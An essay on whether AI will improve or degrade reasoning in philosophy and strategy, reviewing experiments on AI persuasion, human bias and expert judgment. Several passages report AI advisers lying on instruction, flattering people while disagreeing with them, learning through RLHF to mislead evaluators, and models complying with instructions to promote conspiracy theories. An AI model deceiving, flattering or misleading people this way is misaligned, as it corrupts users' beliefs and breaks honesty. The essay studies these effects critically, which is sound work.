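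Shulman's best guess is that AI will hugely improve how people form beliefs and bring them largely into agreement on empirical questions. But he thinks the result will be either much better or much worse than today's situation. Abundant AI labour could produce deep, consistent and appealing propaganda for positions that few human experts would defend, such as the claim that the Earth is a few thousand years old. People rarely pay for a service that openly lies to them, yet many prefer news that flatters their side. They might accept an AI that treats their religion or politics as beyond question and reasons normally about everything else.

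### What philosophers can already use

Philosophers can benefit from AI that falls short of superintelligence. In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, Clay and Ontiveros argued in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* that AI could do for philosophy something like what writing did. They had in mind tools that suggest relevant papers and objections, summarise a literature, show how positions bear on one another, answer as a given philosopher would, turn arguments into formal logic, or draw out their consequences. They argued that these tools would help philosophers find more errors in their reasoning and more plausible alternatives to their views, and so reach more true beliefs.

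The last step seems nearly undeniable largely because of its wording. Clay and Ontiveros understand an error as something that tends to lead to falsehood and a plausible alternative as one that might well be true. A tool that finds errors in this sense is bound to help, but a real tool may be mistaken about what it reports as an error. Clay and Ontiveros accept that philosophers would have to check such output, for instance by deciding whether one proposition really supports another. They also expected the tools to be much less useful if philosophers took no part in developing them. In a discussion on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a reader credits the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel with raising the case in which this checking fails because someone has AI write a paper and simply approves it.

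Clay and Ontiveros thought the simpler tools might arrive within ten years, but they were confident only that the ones for formal logic and reasoning had a good chance of arriving by 2100. Less than three years later, the Forethought philosopher Will MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had got the mathematics he needed for a new theory in population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different people, from AI. On his theory, variety is good in itself, so each additional life of the same kind adds less value. He'd had the central idea at least a year and a half earlier but lacked the training to express it in the general form he wanted. He said nearly all the help came from ChatGPT's Pro version, which once spent 70 minutes on a question and cost him about $1,000 in his busiest month.

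MacAskill also asked the model for as many counterarguments as possible to one of his views. It produced 20, of which most were worthless and one was very much on point. He suggests that analytic philosophy could be entering a golden age, with some people becoming two to four times as productive, especially in the more formal areas. He expects most of the profession to be slow to notice.

The value of the 20 counterarguments depends heavily on the reader. Suppose an impressively accurate philosopher recognises a good objection 80% of the time and mistakes a bad one for a good one 10% of the time. From a list with one good objection and 19 bad ones, that philosopher will accept an average of 0.8 good objections and 1.9 bad ones. If they mistake bad objections for good ones only 2% of the time, the good objections they accept will outnumber the bad by about two to one. MacAskill says that using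 AI well takes an intuition for when it is "bullshitting you", so the same list may help a less skilled user far less, or even leave them worse off.

MacAskill gives examples of errors that this intuition has to catch. A model may define a concept one way on page three and another way on page eight. One model gave his collaborator, Christian Tarsney, a supposed proof of one of Tarsney's conjectures, but the proof was wrong. Other proofs assumed something very close to what they were supposed to show. MacAskill had several AIs check the work, but he still never read their output the way he would read a person's writing.

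He also describes his own project as close to a best case. Population ethics has well-defined problems and a large literature, and few mathematicians have worked on it, so a model good at mathematics has a lot to contribute. His results in macrostrategy were much more mixed. AI was excellent at supplying examples and facts from unfamiliar sciences, but when he needed insight or precision, he got something like the work of a management consultant or a high school student. His testimony is good evidence that AI speeds up one talented philosopher in the part of the subject most like mathematics, but much weaker evidence about strategy.

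Some philosophers doubt that tools can take over parts of their work without changing the rest. When Daily Nous readers discussed PhilLit, an AI tool for searching the literature, many objected to treating the search as drudgery because they see finding and reading other people's work as part of doing philosophy. Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers' Discussion of AI* includes a model's statement that this objection was unexpected. The readers may also have a practical point, since someone who has read the literature is better placed to notice when an AI's summary of it is wrong.

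### Whether more argument favours the truth

One reason for optimism is that people may be better at judging arguments than at producing them. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), propose that people evolved to reason in order to persuade others and to evaluate others' attempts to persuade them. People often reason badly alone because they look for support for what they already think. In Mercier and Sperber's theory, people are lazy about producing reasons, since listeners will object to poor ones, but they are more demanding about other people's reasons, since accepting a bad one may harm them.

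If that is right, a group of biased people can still reason well, because each member argues for their own side and the others look for flaws in the argument. *Mandevillian intelligence* describes this as a division of labour, in which the bias that misleads a person working alone becomes useful in a discussion. AI could then help by supplying more reasons on every side. In *Bonus*, a 2025 80,000 Hours episode about disagreements over AI, Mercier explains why even superhuman AI would not be very persuasive.

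The theory also suggests how AI might do harm. *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) argues that people who reason to defend an opinion can hold on to false beliefs and tend to favour decisions that are easy to justify over better ones. Someone who asks a chatbot to support a view they already hold has little motive to scrutinise its reasons, even though they come from outside, because they want to accept them. The chatbot saves them the effort of producing reasons but doesn't argue against them. They would do better to ask it to attack the view, as MacAskill did.

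Readers who try to be careful will still catch some flaws more easily than others. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, a study of how people rate five kinds of fallacy, participants found it easiest to see the weakness of attacks on a speaker's character and hardest to see the weakness of slippery slopes and appeals to ignorance, which treat the lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. These last two are tempting in AI strategy, where people often have to reason about chains of future events and dangers that nobody has yet observed.

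The mechanism could also work in public debate. In The Argument's *Who is arguing for?*, Jerusalem Demsas responds to Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg journalist who grew cynical about debate because AI can write a cogent-sounding case for almost anything. Demsas agrees that good writing no longer indicates good thinking. But she argues that debaters mainly need to convince the silent audience, who can compare an argument with the best reply to it. Once everybody can sound cogent, she expects the arguments themselves to decide which side wins over the undecided, and she expects AI to improve the worst arguments and force the best ones to improve too.

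With equal access to AI, a clumsy writer with a sound argument would no longer lose to an eloquent writer with a weak one just because of the prose. But readers can judge the arguments only if they can find the flaws in them. One reader of The Argument finds it harder to say exactly what is wrong with AI-assisted writing, because the smooth prose hides gaps in the argument. When two such pieces disagree, they often don't address each other's points, and it is hard to find exactly where they conflict. The same reader accepts that AI would favour whoever is right if it found the most defensible version of every argument, but doubts that current models can do this. Demsas is more optimistic about their analytical ability.

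Another reader points out that people have limited time, so even if they can judge an argument after reading it, they have to decide beforehand whether to read it, and style used to help with that. Suppose a strategist has time to read ten papers out of a hundred, of which twenty are sound. If clumsy writing helped them avoid enough weak papers, five of their ten might be sound. If style no longer helps, only two will be sound on average, even if the strategist perfectly judges every paper they read. The loss grows if AI also adds more weak papers to the pool.

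Many institutions already have this problem. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026) explains that they relied on the difficulty of writing to limit submissions. Now newspapers, academic journals and courts receive more than their staff can handle. Demsas's audience may be wise, but its time is limited, so her argument works best for a two-person debate with a large audience and less well for a field in which a few hundred readers face thousands of arguments. AI could do some of the screening, if it can tell which arguments are worth a person's time.

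### Judging and faking

Optimists usually argue that judging good work is easier than producing it. Parfit's readers, for example, can follow arguments they could never have come up with, and MacAskill found it fairly easy to learn what a kernel (a type of mathematical function) was once a model had used one. Pessimists worry that even if recognising a great paper is easier than writing one, writing something that passes for a great paper may be easier still.

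AI makes it easier both to judge arguments and to make weak ones convincing, and the dispute is over which it helps more. Optimists can point out that a bad argument has to fool every reader, since anyone who finds the flaw can show it to the rest. Pessimists can reply that training rewards models for arguments whose flaws the graders miss, and that a philosopher who finds a flaw may still convince nobody else.

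Shulman's plan at least tests directly whether it is still easier to judge an argument than to fake a good one, by training an AI to deceive people and seeing whether it gets caught. The test can show this on questions with known answers, but in ethics a successful deception would look just like a good argument.

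## Whether people can tell sound arguments from weak ones without feedback

Psychologists can test whether readers notice bad arguments by using questions with known answers and withholding those answers from participants. If people can recognize a bad argument by reading it, they should reject it without being told the right answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments that come close to this test.

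### An adviser that is always wrong

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Many of the questions were counterintuitive. For example, one asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-ten size. The answer is day nine, but day five is tempting. Students who tried the questions beforehand got 47% right, about the same as guessing.

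Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it defended the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation (ground-truth feedback), and others never did.

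The table shows how many people ended up choosing the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Participant's own answer to the fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low confidence | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Low confidence | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Correct, very high confidence | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
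| 3 | Correct, very high confidence | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | High confidence | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | High confidence | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

People learned to rely less on a bad adviser only when they got feedback. Even then, most people in the first experiment still took its advice after seeing it fail four times in a row. In the second experiment, four wrong answers in a row without feedback did not reduce the adviser's influence.

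Those participants had little idea of the answer to the fifth question, so they may have had no good reason to resist. In the third experiment, resisting was much easier because the fifth conversation was about the question that each of the 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong talked students out of their correct answer 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right did so 38% of the time. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the adviser's record of being wrong did not make students any harder to persuade.

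Much of the persuasion came from the arguments themselves. Some students in the third experiment had no conversation with the AI and saw only a line stating which answer it considered correct. Without feedback, fewer than one in five of them switched answers on the last question.

People noticed some signs that an adviser was unreliable. In the second experiment, they estimated that the adviser that was always right had made fewer errors than the others, yet they relied on all three equally. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still took its advice afterwards. They were unsure whether it had made honest mistakes or was following instructions to mislead them.

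In the fourth experiment, some participants spoke to GPT-5 and others to a fellow participant who had to defend an assigned answer. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The gap was already there in the first conversation, when participants who disagreed with their adviser ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. Trust in the AI therefore started high and fell only after people saw evidence of errors. Nearly all of those who spoke to the AI correctly guessed that it was an AI, so they had not mistaken it for a knowledgeable person.

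The human advisers were ordinary people who often knew little about the questions, so a professional might have done better. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, on social and political issues and found the AI more persuasive.

### When the truth has an advantage

For a field that has to filter arguments, whether AI persuades people more often when it is right matters more than how often it persuades them overall. A persuader's extra success when arguing for a true claim is called the truth advantage. In the first experiment, Jones and colleagues found no truth advantage on the final question. The adviser won 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, and the difference was not significant.

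Across all four experiments combined, in disagreements where the adviser's record could not distort the comparison, the AI won 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. Almost all of this gap came from people who were confident in their own answers. The gap was about one percentage point for someone who was 50% confident and about 17 points for someone who was 90% confident.

Knowledge seems to explain this. As the confidence of people with the right answer rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated chance of talking them out of it fell from 82% to 60%. For people with the wrong answer, the estimated chance of correcting them fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range. So people who knew something had some protection against false arguments and remained fairly open to true ones. But confidence is a poor sign of knowledge. Participants were at least 90% confident in only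 about a fifth of their answers, and 45% of those were wrong.

Discussion also seems to help people tell true answers from false ones. People who saw only the AI's answer were no more likely to accept it when it was true, even if they felt sure of their own answer. In a conversation, they could challenge the AI's argument until it failed, and sometimes the AI conceded. It did so in 8% of the conversations in which it defended a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a true one. It conceded more than half the time when it had to argue that the sourdough reaches half its size on day five. Without the conversations in which the AI conceded, the overall truth advantage falls just short of statistical significance.

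This protection may not last. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed some of the hardest positions to defend, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes conceded even on the questions that remained.

In the fourth experiment, being right seemed to help human advisers more than it helped the AI. Humans won 65% of the final disagreements when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, while the AI won 78% and 63%. The study was too small to establish that people and AI differ in this way, and much of the gap between the humans' two figures came from advisers who had to argue against their own answer. These advisers did badly when they had to talk someone out of an answer that both had initially got right. When the human adviser and participant had disagreed from the start, the adviser won 56% of the time when right and 43% when wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.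 Philosophers usually believe what they argue, so these figures are probably the better guide to ordinary philosophical debate.

We can roughly estimate how such rates could affect a field by using the earlier example of 20 sound arguments and 80 weak ones. The estimate assumes that readers accept sound arguments as often as participants accepted true answers from these advisers, and weak arguments as often as they accepted false answers.

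| Source of the arguments | Sound accepted | Weak accepted | Sound share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | 16 | 50 | 24% |
| Human adviser who disagreed from the start | 11 | 34 | 25% |

If readers accepted arguments at random, 20% of the arguments they accepted would be sound. They do not do much better than that with arguments from either sincere people or the AI. They filter the AI's arguments almost as well as sincere people's, but they accept nearly 50% more of them. Physics puzzles differ from philosophy papers, and readers have usually done more than chat about a paper for a few minutes before they accept it. But the example suggests that AI could fill a field with weak arguments even if people judged its arguments about as well as they judge each other's.

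### Flattery, effort and what the experiments leave out

Jones and colleagues also looked for features of the conversations that went with success. Flattery stood out. When the AI disagreed with someone, the odds that it would win them over were about 1.5 times as high if it flattered them. If it did so in its first message, they were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers allowed for how the participant had opened the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. (A model that flatters someone while disagreeing with them is also a different problem from one that simply agrees, which a later section covers.)

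Misleading statements were also associated with success. Appeals to authority were associated with failure, but this link disappeared once the researchers considered all the features together. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% of comparable conversations with GPT-4.5, so flattery is not the only way for a model to be persuasive.

People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, resisted persuasion best. A participant one standard deviation above average on this trait was about four percentage points less likely to be persuaded. Students who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. These were mostly undergraduates rating their own knowledge, so this result is weak evidence about professionals.

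People also differ in how easily they are persuaded, which an average hides. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued with people about propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid", and the participants gave their opinions after every message. About half barely changed their minds. The rest shifted a lot early on, then moved partway back. A philosophical field might therefore keep some sceptics however persuasive AI became. But propositions like these have no agreed answer, so the study cannot show whether the people who held firm were good judges or merely stubborn.

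Philosophers may do better than the participants in Jones's experiments, for several reasons. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and nobody paid them for correct answers. Conversations in the first averaged little more than a minute. The researchers measured answers immediately, before participants could reconsider overnight or ask a friend. A philosopher can spend a month on an argument, look for replies to it and show it to colleagues. Many philosophers also hold firm views on the big questions, and people may defend their ethics or politics more stubbornly than their beliefs about a topic like sourdough.

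Other differences make weak arguments harder to detect in philosophy than in these experiments. Participants could in principle have worked out most of the answers by thinking carefully, and some of the false positions did not hold up under questioning. A weak argument in ethics may never contradict itself, and thinking longer may not reveal the flaw. The advisers in the experiments were also lying on instruction, and a model that sincerely presents a weak argument may give fewer signs that something is wrong.

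### Whether training favours the convincing

An AI under orders to deceive shows what people will accept. The pessimists' argument also needs training on human approval to make models misleading without such orders. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made an early attempt to measure this. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

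Researchers trained small models to score well with automatic graders that stood in for human ones. The models either answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, or wrote short programs. People then judged the models' work from before and after the training. For the stories, 35 evaluators with experience of this kind of reading had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes and could run tests.

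Training made people approve of the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The false acceptance rate rose sharply:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories, grader built for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Questions about stories, grader built from general user preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

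The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented statistics that sounded authoritative and picked out misleading passages from the story. Before training, a model might switch from defending one answer to defending the other, which made the error easy to spot, but afterwards its arguments were consistent. The programs became harder to read but passed evaluators' simple tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed graders were the cause.

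Later work has undermined much of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. During training, the program cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to find the answer. The automatic graders were not given the stories. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only learn to sound more convincing.

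When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave it the full stories, training with the general grader raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the stories cut as before, it learned little from training, but the earlier pattern of the grader's scores rising while accuracy fell did not recur. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations.

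The original team's reply appears in an earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, on the forum LessWrong. The team says that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that it withheld the stories from the task-specific grader to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The critics answer that the paper never mentioned this, although it presented the training as standard.

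The 2024 figures therefore deserve little weight as evidence about ordinary training. They are more useful for showing what can happen when neither the model nor its grader can find out the right answer, which seems similar to the situation in philosophy. The comparison is imperfect, because a philosopher can read the whole argument, whereas these graders judged claims about a story they had never seen. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products that companies trained on their users' reactions.

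*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments on the related question of what happens to a model's accuracy when it becomes more persuasive. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds. The researchers then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and checked more than 466,000 factual claims the models had made.

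| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.6 | Larger models more accurate, if later training was the same |
| Choosing whichever reply a second model predicted would persuade most (freely available models) | +2.3 | Share of accurate claims fell by 2 points |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o | +3.5 | Share of accurate claims fell by about 13 points |
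| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | Share of accurate claims fell by 10 to 16 points in the most persuasive models |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 | Not a main focus of the study |
| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations | No clear effect | Share of accurate claims rose by 5 points |

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Emotional stories and appeals to people's moral values worked less well than claims presented as facts. Overall, the models were fairly accurate, with 81% of their claims more true than false. But under the combination of settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the models made 22 claims per conversation instead of about six, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate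 instead of 16%.

Models seem to persuade people by saying more, and they seem to become less careful when pushed to say more. The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, extra false claims did not make models more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

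The evidence partly supports the idea that optimising for what convinces people reduces accuracy. Choosing the most persuasive replies, the method closest to the mechanism pessimists describe, reduced accuracy only slightly. That method also selected replies that changed people's opinions, whereas companies usually train models on people's approval. Accuracy fell far more in the new version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its training for outsiders to know why.

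A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of their initial change in opinion. It is less clear whether people would have such conversations outside an experiment, since these participants were paid to take part. That doubt does not apply to a philosopher who chooses to spend an afternoon working through a theory with a chatbot.

Models write in much the same style even when no one has told them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The models appealed to logic in 69% of replies, compared with 23% of human replies to similar questions on Reddit. Good advisers also give reasons, so this doesn't prove manipulation, and the simulated users had no real beliefs to change. Still, anyone who asks a chatbot an ordinary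 question is likely to get something resembling the style that worked best in Hackenburg's experiments.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The most encouraging evidence comes from studies of people who believe conspiracy theories. In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and two colleagues found that conversations with AI reduced these beliefs, which have a reputation for being nearly impossible to argue against. *Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up, concludes that the AI succeeded mainly by giving people relevant and well-reasoned counterevidence. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues extended the approach to theories about events that were still developing.

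These results are evidence that people can be persuaded to change their views, and they support the optimists' hope that a patient AI with a large supply of evidence can correct errors that other people have failed to correct. But the AI in these studies argued only for the better-supported side.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, it lowered belief by 12 points when arguing against the theory and raised it by 14 when arguing for it. The difference between the sizes of these effects was not significant. The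 ordinary version of GPT-4o changed beliefs by about as much and promoted the theories just as readily.

People also liked the misleading AI better. They rated its arguments as stronger, found it more informative and less adversarial, and trusted AI more afterward. This may be partly because they had chosen theories they found half-believable, so the AI that argued for a theory was taking their side rather than challenging them.

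The truth did have an advantage in other respects. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth, people wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Hearing the case against the theory made them much less willing to post in its favour, while hearing the case for it had little effect on what they would post. The researchers suggest that people may take more care over claims they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. Philosophers also have reputations to protect, but publishing a weak argument does them little harm if nobody can show that it is weak.

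Corrections also worked. After promoting the theory, the AI admitted in a second conversation that it had misled the person and rebutted its own false claims. In the first experiment, this left belief in the theory about six points lower than at the start. Philosophers can seldom correct a weak argument so decisively.

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief by 11 points when arguing against conspiracy theories, almost as much as before, but raised belief by only about 5 when arguing for them. Sometimes it refused to argue for a theory or ended up arguing against it, because the facts were against it. The last experiment tested four newer models. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow instructions to promote conspiracies, and lowered belief in them by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied and raised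 belief by 16 to 23 points. Developers can evidently build a model that favours the truth in such cases, but most had not done so.

This study's most relevant finding for philosophy is that even the most accurate conversations in favour of a conspiracy theory raised belief in it. The AI left out context, stressed suggestive facts, or placed true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Someone fact-checking each claim would have found little to correct. Weak arguments in ethics and strategy also often have premises that are individually reasonable but do not support the conclusion. Telling a model to be accurate helps less with such arguments, because it would have to judge whether the whole argument works, and nobody can check that judgment.

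### Where feedback never comes

In the experiments without feedback, people started out trusting the AI and had little reason to stop. Something similar could happen in philosophy, over years rather than five short conversations. A model could keep supplying weak arguments about population ethics, and its users might never get the negative feedback that made Jones's participants more careful.

People can sometimes reject a bad argument without learning to distrust its source. In the third of those experiments, participants without feedback accepted 81% of the AI's true answers and 48% of its false ones when they disagreed with it in the first four conversations. Yet those whose AI had always been wrong were no warier of it in the fifth. Perhaps they felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. A philosopher who finds a chatbot's argument unconvincing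 also gets no feedback if the field has no answer key.

The protection that exists should be strongest on questions that people already understand well. A specialist who knows the standard objections to a view can check a new argument against them. Newer questions in AI strategy again look more exposed than questions in, say, the theory of knowledge. Readers can also improve their chances by questioning the AI instead of just reading its answer, since the truth advantage appeared only in conversation.

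None of these studies measured how often people accept sound and weak philosophical arguments, or whether AI makes the field as a whole do worse. But they make it hard to argue that attentive readers will usually notice when an argument is weak. For AI to slow progress in absolute terms, the remaining safeguards would also have to fail, including rereading, expert criticism and the objections that AI can supply.

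The third experiment also gives a reason to be careful about testing an AI on questions with known answers before trusting it on others. The adviser talked 67% of people out of a correct answer on the fifth question when feedback had confirmed that it was right on the previous four, compared with 38% when an equally good record went unconfirmed. It was reasonable for people to trust the adviser more after this feedback, but doing so made them easier to mislead. Someone who has seen an AI produce many verified proofs may likewise put too much trust in what it says about ethics.

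## Whether expertise in philosophy or strategy protects against persuasive errors

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. Philosophers and strategists assess arguments for a living, so they might notice errors that mislead other people.

### How philosophers judge moral cases

Philosophers often test moral theories against imaginary cases. The most famous are trolley problems, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. People usually think it is worse to push a man into the vehicle's path than to flip a switch that diverts it onto a side track where it will kill someone. The doctrine of double effect would justify this distinction. It holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect.

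The order in which someone reads two moral cases should not affect which one they judge to be worse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as those of two comparison groups. They designed a larger study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, to give philosophers a better chance of avoiding this effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

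Each participant rated the switch case and one other on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In the other case, someone either pushed a hiker into the vehicle's path or pulled a lever that dropped a person there. The researchers asked half the participants to think of arguments on both sides, imagine other versions of the case, and wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest.

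Across both groups, 24% of people gave pushing and switching the same rating if they read the switch case first, compared with 45% if they read it second. This is mainly because people who had just condemned an act like pushing judged the switch more harshly, rating it 4.2 on average instead of 3.2. Order seemed to affect philosophers slightly less, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Extra reflection did not reduce the effect. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated both of their cases the same in one order and 56% did in the other. That was a bigger shift than among the other philosophers, though this difference could also be due to chance.

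The second half of the study tested the effect of wording. Suppose a disease is about to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving no one. Some participants read this version, and others read the same options described by how many people would die. A similar problem involved a nuclear accident. Philosophers chose the gamble 32% of the time when the first problem they read described the options by lives saved, and 79% when it described them by deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. Philosophers who considered themselves experts on this effect were no less prone to it.

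A writer chooses which case comes first and how to describe it. If the writer wants to show that killing as a means is no worse than killing as a side effect, starting with the push would, on these figures, nearly double the share of readers who treat the two cases alike, without improving the argument. A model trained on readers' approval could learn to do this without anyone intending it.

### What defenders of philosophical expertise reply

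Early experiments on irrelevant influences mostly tested people with no training in philosophy, so philosophers could reply that experts would do better. This reply, known as the expertise defence, is the subject of Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Kevin Tobia and two colleagues point out that the defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better. In their own study, changing whether the participant or someone else was the person acting in a case affected philosophers about as much as non-philosophers, but in the opposite direction, so the philosophers' intuitions were different but not evidently better. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, a 2011 study, found that personality was linked to judgments about free will even among people with verifiable expertise in that debate.

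In the larger study, 40% of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems and double effect. Order affected them just as much, so the effect wasn't limited to philosophers who hadn't made up their minds. In the study of wording, people's choices moved towards an even split after they had seen a problem with the opposite wording. This counts against the psychologist David Mandel's suggestion that the response to wording may be rational because "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be. If he were right, the wording should have had the same effect in the second problem as in the first.

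A better reply is that philosophers' main skill is assessing arguments, which this study barely tested. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite evidence of this skill. Philosophers did unusually well on simple mathematical problems that, like the sourdough question, have tempting wrong answers. In a 1991 study by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. These results suggest that philosophers would accept fewer weak arguments than the students in Jones's experiments did, at least when the flaw is in the logic.

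Training would help less when the flaw is in a premise. If an argument in ethics rests on the claim that two cases are morally alike, a philosopher can check that the conclusion follows and still accept the claim because of how the writer presented the cases. But philosophers return to the same cases for years, in whatever order their colleagues raise them, which may cancel out much of the effect of any one presentation. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they would not expect a leading expert on trolley problems to change her view depending on the order of the cases, although they found no level of expertise that made people less susceptible to order effects.

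Expertise might even help people justify a mistake, though a larger study did not replicate the evidence for this. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases affected which general principles philosophers later endorsed. For example, 62% accepted the doctrine of double effect after one order and 46% after the other. This suggested that an irrelevant detail could change a philosopher's theory as well as their reaction to a single case. In the larger study, the figures were 59% and 62%.

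The larger study did find a similar effect for a different principle. Philosophers who had read about pushing someone were less likely to say that harming a person face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally (22%, compared with 32% of those who had read about the lever). Other academics showed no clear change. On double effect, though, only the other academics' answers clearly depended on which case they had read. The evidence that philosophers are especially good at building principles around a biased judgment is therefore mixed.

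### Consultants with a misleading assistant

A more direct test would be to give experts AI-written advice that is sometimes wrong, on a question with a right answer, and measure how often they accept it. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) did roughly this with consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The 2023 experiment used GPT-4, then the most capable model available, so it is better evidence about the consultants than about current AI.

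In one part of the study, 373 consultants recommended which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with people inside the company. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed the right conclusion. A recommendation was correct if it matched the answer built into the case. The researchers had tested the task beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone just pasted in the materials. BCG uses similar cases to interview job applicants, so the consultants were familiar with this kind of task.

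Without knowing the right answer, other BCG consultants and business students then rated each recommendation from 1 to 10 for how clear, coherent and persuasive it was.

| Group | Correct | Average time | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and guidance on using it | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The groups with the more persuasive recommendations were less often right. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, at least one in seven of the consultants with GPT-4 alone must have got the answer wrong but would have got it right without AI. Among those who also received videos and documents on how to use the model effectively, it was at least one in four. This guidance may have made people trust the model more, though the difference between the two AI groups was only weakly significant.

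It is unclear how much of this was persuasion. Some consultants may have read GPT-4's reasoning and found it convincing, while others may have just used its answer to avoid reading the interviews. Either way, their expertise didn't help because they didn't use it. Expertise also doesn't help a philosopher who asks a model whether an objection works and never works through the objection.

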